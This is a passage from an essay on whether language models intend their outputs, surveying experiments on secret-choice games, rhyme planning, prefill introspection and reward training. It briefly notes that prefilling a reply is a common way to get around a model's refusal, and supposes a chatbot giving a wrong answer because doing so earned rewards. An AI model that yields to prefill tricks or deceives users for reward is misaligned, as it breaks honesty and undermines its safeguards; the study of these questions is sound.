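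Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tried to track the model's secret target through the game. After each turn they copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model which of ten candidates it had selected, so that the question didn't affect the game. With temperature at zero, GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns when the candidates were numbers and on 23% when they were things such as animals. It changed at least once in every game. Luo and colleagues concluded that the model's belief about its target drifts.

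*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* objects that there may have been no belief to drift. The question about the target adds text to the conversation, and the reply shows only what the model favours after reading that text. To test this, the paper's author, Yakov Shkolnikov, gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Their later answers were spread across the ten. He then repeated the game with an added line stating the secret choice, such as number 8. The models now gave about 99.9% of their probability to that option, and the drift almost disappeared. When he let a model sample an option and left the result in the conversation, the model kept to it in about 99% of cases.

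These models could keep a secret once they had one, but they did not choose one when told to. Luo and colleagues' results are consistent with this, although their word "drift" suggests that the model had a target at the start. They trained one small model to give the same answer about its target on later turns as on the first, which cut the rate of change from 37% of turns to 14%. Its answer still changed at least once in 95% of games.

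### Whether hidden reasoning fixes the object

Many reasoning models hide their intermediate steps from the user. Shanahan and colleagues anticipated in a footnote that a chatbot could solve the problem by recording an object in a hidden monologue. Whether this works depends on when the model writes the note and whether the note remains available to it.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested this with a game in which the model, as host, thinks of a word and the other player guesses its letters. After four turns they split the conversation into branches. In one they asked the model for its word. In the others they asked whether its word was a particular one, trying five words that fitted the clues, including the one revealed in the first branch. The model passed if it said yes to that word and no to the other four, and hadn't given the word away earlier.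 The table shows the percentage of 50 games that each model passed.

| Model | Hidden reasoning discarded after each turn | All hidden reasoning kept | Short private note kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

Baldelli and colleagues report that standard chat interfaces discard a model's reasoning after each turn. A model may pick "jazz" in its hidden reasoning and have no record of the word when the player guesses a letter. They document the same failure in ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Private memory helped less when the models played a patient with a secret illness. Even with all its reasoning kept, Qwen3 32B passed only 16% of those games, and one of its common mistakes was telling the user the diagnosis.

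Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model with only the visible conversation cannot play properly. Suppose the clues fit both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses the letter A. The right reply depends on which word is the secret, since only "jazz" contains an A. But the model's odds of giving each reply depend only on the conversation, which is the same for either word, so those odds can't be right for both.

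The proof assumes that either word could have been the secret behind the same conversation. A program that always chose "jazz", or calculated its word from the exact wording of the player's request, would pass without any private memory. So the proof excludes a choice that could have gone either way and left no trace in the text, but not a hidden choice that the text determines.

Huang and colleagues had models think of four numbers and follow the steps of a mathematical magic trick, in which the last remaining number always matches one set aside earlier. Without written reasoning, the best model got a match in 26% of trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got one in all 150 trials. But a model that reasons only after the last question can make up four numbers at that point and work through the whole trick, so its success doesn't show that it had any numbers in mind at the start.

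When the note comes first and stays available, there is a fact about which word the model will give. A random draw may have put "jazz" in the note, but the model's later answers depend on the note.

### The rabbit couplet

The last word of a couplet must both rhyme and make sense. A model could improvise until it reached the end of the line and then look for a word that did both, or it could find the word first and write towards it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, expected to find improvisation when they looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

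The researchers trained a second network to imitate the model using 30 million "features", units that tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a rhyme. They traced which features contributed to each word, then checked the result by strengthening or weakening those features in the original model. In their example, the first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Using greedy decoding, the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

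At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the sound of "grab it" activated features for a rhyme, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line suited to "habit" instead. When they suppressed both and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, they could make the line end in "green". Making the same change anywhere other than the line break had no effect on the last word.

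The features affected the middle of the line too. Those for "rabbit" helped make "like" probable, through features for comparisons, and "like a starving" leads naturally to "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues then added the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about the moon's "gentle light", it originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

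The 70% is how often the model ended a line with a word the researchers had planted. It doesn't measure how often the model plans without interference. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or their tools missed some of the plans. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and their examples come from those successes.

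### Attempts in other models

Results from other models are mixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a similar experiment on the Qwen3 family. In the larger models tested, which have 8 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), weakening one rhyme's features and adding another's at the end of the first line changed the rhyme of the second line.

The words in the middle of the line, however, did little to prepare for the new rhyme. The models were just as likely to reach it from words written for the old rhyme as from words written for the new one. When the researchers stopped steering but kept the words written for the new rhyme, the models returned to the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time. These models therefore showed no strong counterpart to Claude 3.5 Haiku's "like a starving". *What's the plan?* (2026) proposes another way to look for one,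 by deleting the first line and the last word of a couplet and testing whether the model can restore the rhyme from the words in between.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes, which are small classifiers used to detect information in a network's internal activity. The probes identified the coming rhyme much better at the last word of the first line and at the line break than at later positions, and the information at the line break appeared only in larger models. This is weaker evidence than steering because the first line has just ended in "grab it", so a probe might be detecting a memory of that sound rather than a plan for the next line.

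The clearest failure comes from *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tried to reproduce the effect of steering at the line break in models with public weights. When the researchers added a word's features throughout the line, the word appeared in 1,545 lines and came first in 1,540 of them, but the steering never changed the rhyme. The added features seem to have made the model write the word immediately rather than end the line with it. This may reflect which features the available tools can find in these models, since the Qwen3 experiment did change rhymes by steering features for a sound. There is therefore better evidence that open models prepare a rhyme than that they prepare a particular word.

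Planning may also be unusually easy to detect in rhyme. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), a study of small models, reports that rhyme groups have features of their own, probably because poems and nursery rhymes are common in the training text. The researchers found no comparable features for code or cooking, but they note that a model could still plan in those areas in ways their method cannot detect.

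### Why both results can be true

The couplet and the guessing game are consistent with each other, though they seem to conflict if we ask whether models plan in general. In the couplet, the visible text favours "rabbit", which rhymes with "grab it" and goes with a carrot. The model can work out the same candidate every time from the same first line, without private memory. Baldelli and colleagues' proof leaves this kind of hidden choice possible, because the text determines it. In the guessing game, the text doesn't favour a piano over a teapot.

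The two tasks also differ in when the word becomes useful. A model can predict "like" better if it has already selected "rabbit" to end the line, so training to predict the next token could encourage it to find the rhyme early. In the guessing game, a model doesn't need an object to write "DONE" or to answer that the object isn't alive. It can select one when the player asks what the object was.

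So a model can plan some parts of a reply in advance and leave others undecided. It might select a rhyme before starting a line, with nothing settled about the next stanza. If the reply also mentions a title already in mind, that title may not exist until someone asks for it.

### From representing a word to intending it

It is possible to represent a later word without intending to write it. Someone hearing the couplet for the first time may guess "rabbit" before the poet gets there. Anscombe noted that "I am going to be sick" is usually a prediction, whereas "I am going to take a walk" usually expresses an intention. A language model is trained to predict text, which might suggest that its "rabbit" is only a prediction, like the listener's.

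But unlike a listener's guess about what the poet will say, the model's "rabbit" features helped to produce the line. If they were a prediction, it was a self-fulfilling one. The philosopher David Velleman argued in *Practical Reflection* (1989) that human intentions are expectations of this kind, which people fulfil because they want to know what they are doing. On his view, the model would have part of an intention but would still need something like that desire.

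Causing the line isn't enough to make the "rabbit" features an intention either. When people say "stew", they round their lips for the vowel while still pronouncing the "s". Something in the speaker represents the coming vowel and shapes the earlier sound to suit it, but few speakers know they do this, and it wouldn't usually be called a separate intention. The "rabbit" features could be a longer-range version of the same thing. They do support a limited kind of directedness, since "like" became more probable in Claude 3.5 Haiku partly because of the word it would lead to.

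Michael Bratman's account of plans, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), gives a more demanding standard. Suppose a woman intends to fly to Boston tomorrow. Her intention settles whether to go, so she stops weighing it up. It is stable, in that she won't reopen the question without a good reason, such as a storm. It also guides further steps, because she has to work out how to get to the airport and she turns down a dinner at home that would clash. Plans usually start with gaps, which people fill in as they go.

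The evidence is strongest for guidance of further steps. Choosing an ending and then finding words that lead to it looks like filling the gaps in a partial plan. But this evidence comes mainly from one model, and the Qwen3 results count against such guidance.

The evidence that the model settles on a word in advance is weaker. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, which looks more like leaning towards one of them than deciding on it. Similarly, a woman who is leaning towards Boston but might go to Chicago doesn't yet intend to go to either.

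Hardly anyone has tested whether a model's plan is stable. A person who had settled on "rabbit" would try to get back to it if someone changed the middle of her line. Qwen3 models returned to the original rhyme from words written for another one, but this doesn't show that a plan survived, because the first line was still there and a model that picked a rhyme only at the last moment would have done the same. A better test would be to find the planned word, change the middle of the line so that a different rhyme fitted better, and see whether the model returned to the planned word or switched to the better fit.

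Bratman also expects a plan to fit the agent's other aims. A poet writing a rhyming couplet who found herself heading for "green" after "light" would notice and look for another word. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the line to suit "green" and lost the rhyme. This is weak evidence against an aim of rhyming that controls the model's choice of word, because the researchers had forced the "green" feature on and the model may have been unable to reject it.

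A model that plays Hangman with a private note does better on some of these points than the poet. It settles on a word in the note, keeps that word over many turns and uses it to answer every guess about letters. But it keeps the note because its instructions require a private memory, and it plays because a user asked it to. A person can adopt an aim that someone else suggests, and the aim is then hers too. The Hangman results don't show whether the model has done this or is only carrying out the user's plan.

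## Words inserted into a model's reply: can it tell what it meant to say?

Many language models let a developer write the beginning of the model's reply, called a prefill. The model receives this text in the same form as words it generated itself and continues from there. Prefills let researchers test whether a model has any grasp of what it was doing, which Anscombe's account requires and the rhyme experiments don't address. A woman who finds a strange word in her own letter can usually tell whether she meant to write it. If a model can do the same, and its answer depends on the state it was in before the word appeared, it is doing more than rereading the transcript.

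### The word "bread"

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a test of this on Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word came to mind. Before the model could answer, he put a random word, such as "bread", in its reply. Then he asked whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The model typically said it was an accident.

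This answer shows very little by itself. Anyone who read the exchange could guess that "bread" was a mistake. Anthropic also trains its models to distance themselves from text that users insert into their replies, because prefilling a reply is a common way to get around a refusal. Mentioning an accident in the question also makes an apology more likely.

Lindsey therefore changed the model's earlier internal activity without changing the text. To get a pattern for "bread", he recorded the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) just before it answered "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for 100 other words. He then added this pattern to the activations at the sentence about the painting, which came before the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 now claimed more often that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason for thinking of the word. In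 one of Lindsey's two examples it confidently gave a plausible reason, while in the other it noticed that its reason was bizarre and backed away from it.

He repeated the experiment with 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and had another model judge whether each reply claimed the word or disowned it. Several controls narrow down the explanation:

- Adding the pattern for some other random word did not have the same effect, so it isn't enough to disturb the network.
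- Adding the "bread" pattern after the inserted word, at the question about whether it was an accident, had no similar effect either. The model's answer therefore doesn't change just because "bread" is active when it answers.
- Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence word for word, in case the pattern had overwritten what it had read.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the newest of the nine released models he tested, showed the largest effect, and many of the others showed a smaller one. The models differ in too many ways for him to say why. He warns that introspection failed more often than it succeeded across his experiments, that he used only one or a few wordings of each prompt, and that injected patterns don't occur in training or ordinary use. A pattern may also represent something in the model other than the word he intended. He doesn't claim that the ability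 has the philosophical significance it has in people.

### What the model consults

Lindsey describes two ways a model could decide whether a word was its own. It could ignore its earlier state and work out again, from the text, what it would have said, or it could consult a stored record of what it had been about to say. Similarly, a man who finds "caviar" on an old shopping list might reason that he never buys caviar, or he might remember writing the list and know that he wrote "carrots". Only in the second case does he remember what he intended. Lindsey allows that a model might do something in between.

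The injection rules out a model that only rereads the text, since the text was the same with and without it. But it doesn't show that the model consulted a stored intention. The pattern was added at the sentence, so the network may have represented the sentence as though the painting had something to do with bread. If the model then worked out afresh what word the sentence suggests, "bread" would seem reasonable. The model's ability to copy the sentence doesn't exclude this, because a reader can copy a line perfectly and still read something into it.

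A separate test gives another reason for caution. Lindsey made the same request and added a pattern, but let the model write its own answer. Opus 4.1 was best at naming the planted word while still copying the sentence when he added the pattern about two-thirds of the way through the network's layers. Adding the pattern at that depth did not make the model accept a prefilled word; adding it slightly over halfway through worked best for that. If the pattern had given the model an intention to say "bread", one would expect the depth that best made it say the word to also make it accept the word as its own.

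In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) changed the earlier state in a less artificial way, using the open model Llama-3.1-70B. As a network processes text, it stores intermediate results for every token and uses them later. The researchers replaced the stored results for one question with those for another.

In one case they asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and prefilled the answer with "Haggis is". They had told the model to say afterwards whether someone had prefilled its answer, and it tended to detect the prefill. They then replaced the stored results for the question with those for "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". Across the five subjects they tested, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four subjects and 0.16 in the other.

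The replacement also worked in reverse. When the model had chosen a food freely and the researchers then gave it the stored results for the haggis question, it said its own answer had been prefilled. They produced this mistake in all eight subjects they tried. Waiting until the model had finished its answer and was about to give a verdict made no difference, so the model seems to compare the answer with the stored results only when it has to report.

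G. and Lindsey think those stored results hold the model's intention to talk about a particular topic. But the stored results also hold the question. After the replacement, the model is like someone who was asked to describe haggis and finds an answer about pizza under her name. She could tell that something was wrong without remembering any plan. The cases without a replacement are harder to explain this way, because haggis is a good answer to a request to think of a food. To detect that prefill, the model needs some indication that it would have picked a different food. This could be a stored choice or a fresh estimate based on its habits, which are strong. When the researchers ran each open-ended prompt 50 times, the model's choice of topic varied much less than the same network's had before its later training.

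### Recognising one's own writing

Someone can also disown a text because it doesn't sound like her. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a study involving the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether models can tell their own text from text someone has inserted. The researchers used 1,527 harmless either/or questions generated by GPT-5, such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in seven different wordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other choice, and later asked the model to answer "me" or "not me".

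Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never called its own text foreign. With the most helpful prompting the researchers tried, it detected 95% of insertions into a passage marked as its thinking. But it often returned to its usual preference without calling the text foreign, or called the text foreign and followed it anyway.

| Where the text was inserted | "Not me", but kept to the inserted choice | "Me", but abandoned the inserted choice |
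|---|---|---|
| First words of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Passage marked as thinking | 11% | 25% |
| A whole earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

A person who has chosen indie games and finds that someone has written "blockbusters" on her form would normally both object and correct it. Opus 4.5 did one without the other in about a third of cases or more. Wang and colleagues found that having another model reword the inserted thinking made Anthropic's models much better at detecting it, but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. That depended mainly on which choice the inserted thinking supported.

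Other cues had nothing to do with intention. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.5 pointed to hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally left in another model's messages, and removing the tags changed its verdicts. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the programming work it saw, including most of its own successes. When the researchers asked models to continue a conversation containing a replaced reply, only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 remarked on the replacement unprompted, and only rarely.

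This study tests ownership only in the sense of authorship. A novelist may recognise a page as hers from the style while having no idea what she meant by it. Lindsey's question about whether the word was an accident comes closer to testing intention. He also manipulated the model's earlier state, which provides evidence of a kind that a purely behavioural study can't.

### Noticing that something is odd

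Much of the research that followed Lindsey's paper took up a different experiment in it. He told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. This experiment tests whether the model can detect an anomaly, and doesn't give it any output to accept or reject as its own.

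Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of its coherent replies, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple", whatever concept the researchers had injected. Correct guesses also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something has happened but not what, and that they sometimes name the right concept because the injection makes them more likely to produce that word.

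The researchers also replaced the model's "Ok." at the start of the conversation with a stray word such as "Bread." When they did this without injecting anything, neither model ever reported a thought, so an odd word in the transcript was not enough to make either model report an odd internal state.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the machinery behind detection in Gemma 3 27B. Some features in the later layers push the model towards answering "No" by default. A very large number of earlier features each respond weakly to some kinds of disturbance, and together they can suppress the "No". When the researchers blocked this suppression, detection fell from about 40% to 10%. In OLMo, another open model, reliable detection first appeared after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies. Naming the concept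 relied on largely separate machinery in later layers.

A model can detect some injections even when they stop before the question. In Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues' *Latent Introspection* (2026), the model could rely only on stored results from earlier in the conversation. When the prompt explained how such detection might work, the model detected 39.9% of injections, with 0.8% false alarms. This supports the idea that a model can use its past states, which Lindsey's prefill experiment also requires, but it isn't evidence that any of those states is an intention.

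The blog post *Introspection or entropy?* argues that these reports may not involve introspection. In 14 open models, injecting a concept tended to make the model less sure of the answer it would otherwise have given. Answers that would have been a firm "no" moved towards "yes", even when the question was whether the Earth is flat. A model asked whether it had detected a thought about oceans moved towards "yes" just as much when the injected concept was masquerades as when it was oceans.

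None of this explains away the prefill result. If an injection only made models less sure of themselves, or only registered as an anomaly, the pattern for any word should have made Opus 4.1 more willing to accept "bread", but only a matching pattern did. *Introspection or entropy?* accepts that some models use their earlier internal states to decide whether a prefilled output was theirs. The detection studies also can't be used to support claims about ownership. Lindsey found that detecting an injection and judging ownership were most sensitive to injections at different depths of the network, which suggests that the two abilities work differently.

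### People who claim what they did not choose

People also make mistakes about what they meant to do. In an experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005, participants looked at pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked for their reasons, but on some trials he used a card trick to hand over the other one. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Many explained a choice they had not made, and one man said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. The researchers called this choice blindness.

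The closest parallel to the face experiment is Wang and colleagues' experiment, in which a model with a settled preference reads an argument for the opposite preference under its own name and usually accepts it as its own. The tasks are too different for a comparison of acceptance rates to mean much. Lindsey's experiment differs because Opus 4.1 mostly rejected the wrong word until Lindsey altered its earlier state, whereas the participants accepted the wrong face even though nobody had altered their original preferences.

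His result looks more like one that the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley published in 1999. Two people moved a computer pointer together over a screen of small pictures, stopping every half minute or so. One secretly worked for the experimenters and sometimes forced the pointer to stop on a particular picture, such as a swan. The other, the real participant, heard the word "swan" through headphones. Participants rated the stop as more intentional when they heard the word one or five seconds beforehand than when they heard it thirty seconds beforehand or just afterwards.

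In both experiments, a planted idea produced a claim of intention if it came before the outcome and matched it. Wegner thought the feeling of willing an action normally arises the same way, with people inferring that they caused an event because a fitting thought came shortly before it. He concluded that the feeling is no guide to what caused the action. Critics such as the philosopher Alfred Mele reply that people can be wrong about a forced stop in a laboratory while their intentions still cause most of what they do.

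People invent reasons too. Lederman and Mahowald compare their results with Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 paper on how people explain their own behaviour. In one of its studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and most often preferred the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position.

A model that claims a word it never chose and invents a reason for it may still have intentions, because people do both and still act intentionally. But these parallels don't show that the model has intentions. We know from the rest of their lives that the people in these experiments had them. A simple program that compared a stored prediction of its output with what appeared on the screen could also be tricked by someone who edited the prediction, and nobody would infer that the program had meant to say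 anything.

### Practical knowledge or a good guess

Anscombe discussed a man who says "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B. His mistake is in what he did, not in what he said. On the surface, a model that calls "bread" an accident responds similarly. It treats the word as the mistake, rather than concluding from the transcript that it must have been thinking about bread.

But an agent has practical knowledge while acting, and Anscombe, borrowing a phrase from Aquinas, called it "the cause of what it understands". In Lindsey's experiment, the earlier state did not cause the word, because Lindsey inserted it. If a woman is about to say "bread" when someone plays a recording of her voice saying it, she might sincerely claim that she said it on purpose. Her intention was real, but she didn't say the word, and the model that accepts "bread" is at best in the same position.

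A stronger test would combine this experiment with the one on rhymes. Researchers could plant a feature for "green" as the end of the line, let the model write the line, and then ask whether it meant to end on that word. If the model answered yes when the planted feature had led it to "green", but no when someone had typed the word in, its report would seem to depend on the state that produced the line.

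The model may also only be estimating how likely it was to say the word. Lindsey suggests roughly this mechanism, a circuit that checks how well the output fits the model's earlier predictions. Wang and colleagues' results give this some support. Of the four models that detected insertions better than chance, three were more likely to miss them when the inserted text supported the choice they usually made. But a speaker can be likely to say something without meaning to, as when a man habitually calls his daughter by her sister's name.

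Sampling provides a way to test whether a model's verdicts about what it meant to say follow likelihood. Sampling occasionally picks a word to which the model assigned a low probability. If its verdicts follow likelihood, the model should disown some of these words, although it generated them, and accept likely words that someone else typed. People don't usually disown a remark because it was out of character, since they can be surprised that they said it and still know that they meant it.

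Keshet claims that models have no point of view from which to endorse or disown an output. This is harder to maintain as a claim about their behaviour, because Opus 4.1 does disown outputs, and whether it does so depends partly on its internal state before they appeared. He could reply that comparing a word with a stored prediction does not amount to taking responsibility for it, and these experiments don't suggest he would be wrong.

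## A chatbot trained by reward: does training give its outputs a purpose?

A language model that has had only pretraining may respond to "My cactus is turning yellow" with another gardening question, because such sentences often appear in lists of questions on the web. After reward training, the same network usually responds with advice about watering, partly because advice earned rewards during training. The experiments on rhymes and inserted words tested whether the model had an internal state directed at a word. Reward training might give outputs a purpose in another way, by selecting them because of their effects.

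### How a reward changes the odds

In reward training, an algorithm makes a model's sampled replies more probable if they score well. For mathematics or code, a program may score the reply by checking the answer. For open-ended requests, people usually compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second network to predict which one people will prefer.

Suppose that the model has only three possible replies to the message about the cactus, and that only the advice earns a reward, of 1. As with single tokens, the exponential formula turns a raw score for each reply into a probability. On average, one step of training changes the score of reply i by

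step size × pᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄)

where pᵢ is the reply's probability, Rᵢ is its reward, and R̄ is the average reward, which counts each reply in proportion to its probability. The advice has a probability of 0.3, so R̄ is 0.3. With a step size of 1, the score for the advice rises by 0.3 × (1 − 0.3), or 0.21, and the other two scores fall. The exponential formula then gives the new probabilities.

| Reply | Reward | Probability before | Change in score | After one step | After five steps |
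|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another question | 0 | 0.50 | −0.15 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Advice | 1 | 0.30 | +0.21 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| A joke | 0 | 0.20 | −0.06 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

These changes are averages over the replies the model might sample. In the simplest version of the algorithm, nothing changes if the model samples the question or the joke, because the reward is 0. If it samples the advice, which happens 30% of the time, the three scores change by −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2. This gives the averages in the table. Keshet's statement that training doesn't use sampling therefore holds only for pretraining, where the text already exists. In reward training, a reply can't be rewarded unless the model samples it, and a single rewarded sample can change the odds of later replies.

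If all three replies earned the same reward, Rᵢ − R̄ and the average change would both be zero. Unlike in the example, a real network has no separate score for each complete reply. The algorithm adjusts internal numbers that affect all replies, so rewarding advice about a cactus can also make advice about tax more likely.

If a training text had contained the advice, a step of pretraining would have changed the three scores by the same −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2. So the calculation alone can't give an output a purpose. But reward training moves the network towards or away from its own outputs, depending on what followed when it produced them, whereas pretraining moves it towards text that others wrote, whatever effects that text had.

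### From a bird to a video game

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that behaviour could become action through learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when it sees a red pellet. If it pecks in that state, it gets something good to eat, so a connection forms between the state and pecking. On Dretske's account, the bird's later pecking is an action because three things are true:

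1. An internal state of the bird correlates with a feature of its environment, the presence of red pellets.
2. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with red pellets.

The third condition is meant to ensure that what the state indicates helps to explain the behaviour. A thermostat also has a state that correlates with the temperature and switches on the heating, but a designer made that connection. Dennett asked why learning should matter so much when evolution and design can produce the same arrangement. Butlin accepts Dretske's requirement, noting that without it thermostats and some plants would count as agents.

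He thinks Dretske's criterion is still too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. For example, during training it developed patterns of activity that correlated with pandas, and learned to label a photograph "panda" when those patterns occurred. AlexNet meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything. A heart also has a function, and nobody thinks a heart is an agent.

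According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks sensitivity to instrumental value. An output has instrumental value if it contributes to a good result later, for example by making a later reward possible. AlexNet's answer does not affect which photograph it receives next, and its training supplies the right answer every time. In a video game, each move changes the situation the player faces next, and a move that scores no points may be necessary for a later move to score.

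His main example is DQN, a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari games. It estimates how much reward will follow if it takes an action a in a situation s, and calls this estimate Q(s, a). After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose picking up a key scores nothing but lets the player open a door worth 10 points. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the system makes the whole adjustment each time. The first time the system opens the door, only the estimate for opening it rises, to 10. The second time, picking up the key leads to a situation whose best action has an estimate of 10, so the estimate for picking up the key rises to 0.9 × 10 = 9. The system now picks up the key because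 of what picking it up led to before.

Butlin concludes that something is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. This makes agency depend on a system's history as well as its behaviour. If engineers used supervised learning to train a second network to copy DQN's moves, he would deny that the copy was an agent, because its training did not depend on what the moves led to. DQN remains an agent after its training stops, because its training history still explains its moves.

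This has an awkward consequence for distillation, in which developers train a small model to reproduce a larger model's replies. If reward training made the larger model an agent, a small model that reproduced its replies perfectly might not be one, although no user could tell them apart. Butlin accepts a similar result about "swampman", who forms by chance in a swamp as an exact replica of a living adult and so has no history of learning. He doubts that looking only at what happens just before an output would work better, because neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning at that point. He has a good case that history explains the difference between those two systems, but it is less clear that history settles whether a chatbot gave a particular reply for a reason.

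### One reply or a whole conversation

A model with only pretraining is not an agent by the standard of Butlin's 2022 paper. Its guesses during training don't affect the text it sees next, so it can't learn to make guesses for their effect on that text. Butlin considers whether it might learn to look ahead anyway, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku found a rhyme before writing the line. He says this would not be agency if it only helped the model predict the next word.

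Another of Butlin's distinctions makes reward-trained chatbots harder to classify. In a "multi-armed bandit" problem, a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with different odds. She can learn which machine pays best, but her choices never change the machines, so she gains nothing by preparing for a later move. Butlin says that systems that solve these problems are not generally agents, even though they learn from rewards. The cactus example has this form if we treat each reply as one action, since the model gives a reply, receives a reward and starts again.

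The model produces the reply one token at a time, though, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The reward comes at the end. If the words "First check the soil" tend to lead to a good answer, training can make them more probable because of the words that followed. The same training can therefore be described as a bandit problem, with each reply as one action, or as a series of connected actions, with each token as one action.

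This helps explain his later verdicts. He returned to the subject in "The agency in language agents", which PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, lists as forthcoming in *Inquiry*. According to the teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, he now treats a plain chatbot as a borderline case, because it may learn systematically enough from a conversation's text. He counts a reward-trained chatbot as an agent because its training is sensitive to the instrumental value of tokens, though he notes that developers train it on single prompts rather than conversations. He is most confident about Reflexion, an AI system that evaluates its own attempts and uses the results in later ones.

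The length of an episode affects which replies training favours. Suppose the chatbot can either guess what is wrong with the cactus or ask how often the user waters it, each with a probability of 0.5. A rater who considers only how helpful the reply itself is gives the guess 0.6 and the question 0.4. With a step size of 1, the probability of asking falls from 0.5 to about 0.48. If the conversation instead continues and the rater scores how it ends, the guess still earns 0.6, but the question leads to a correct diagnosis and earns 0.9. The probability of asking then rises from 0.5 to about 0.54. Training now favours the question because the user's answer makes the correct diagnosis possible.

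A thoughtful rater might give the question 0.9 immediately because she can foresee where it will lead. The model would still learn to ask useful questions, but the foresight would be hers. The model would be much like the network that copies DQN, since the later benefit would explain its behaviour only through the rater.

Developers also use reward training on longer tasks, such as writing code, running it and reading the error messages before trying again. The model's outputs then affect its later inputs during training, so this kind of training fits Butlin's account better than rewards for single replies do. We would need to test the trained system's behavior to find out whether it pursues a result through a long task.

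### Whose goal it is

A Kantian would object that training can't give a chatbot a goal of its own, however long the episodes are. Kant contrasted a watch, whose maker decides what it is for and what counts as working well, with a living thing. An organism maintains and repairs itself, so even a single cell has a goal that nobody assigned to it. A language model doesn't maintain or repair itself, and its developers decided that it should first predict text and then earn rewards. If acting requires pursuing one's own goal, the model doesn't act, even though it has a function.

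*Transforming Agency* (2024) also denies that these models are agents. It describes them as language automata and asks how they transform human agency.

One test of the Kantian view is whether we can distinguish a chatbot's malfunction from a deliberate wrong answer. If a railway clerk gives a passenger the wrong time, we can ask whether she made a mistake or wanted him to miss the train. If a watch shows the wrong time, we can only ask whether something went wrong with it. Kantians think chatbots are like watches in this respect. But suppose a chatbot represented the right time and gave the wrong one because doing so had earned rewards. A Kantian could reply that this goal, too, came from its trainers. The test would then depend on the claim it was supposed to support, that a goal from outside can't be the system's own.

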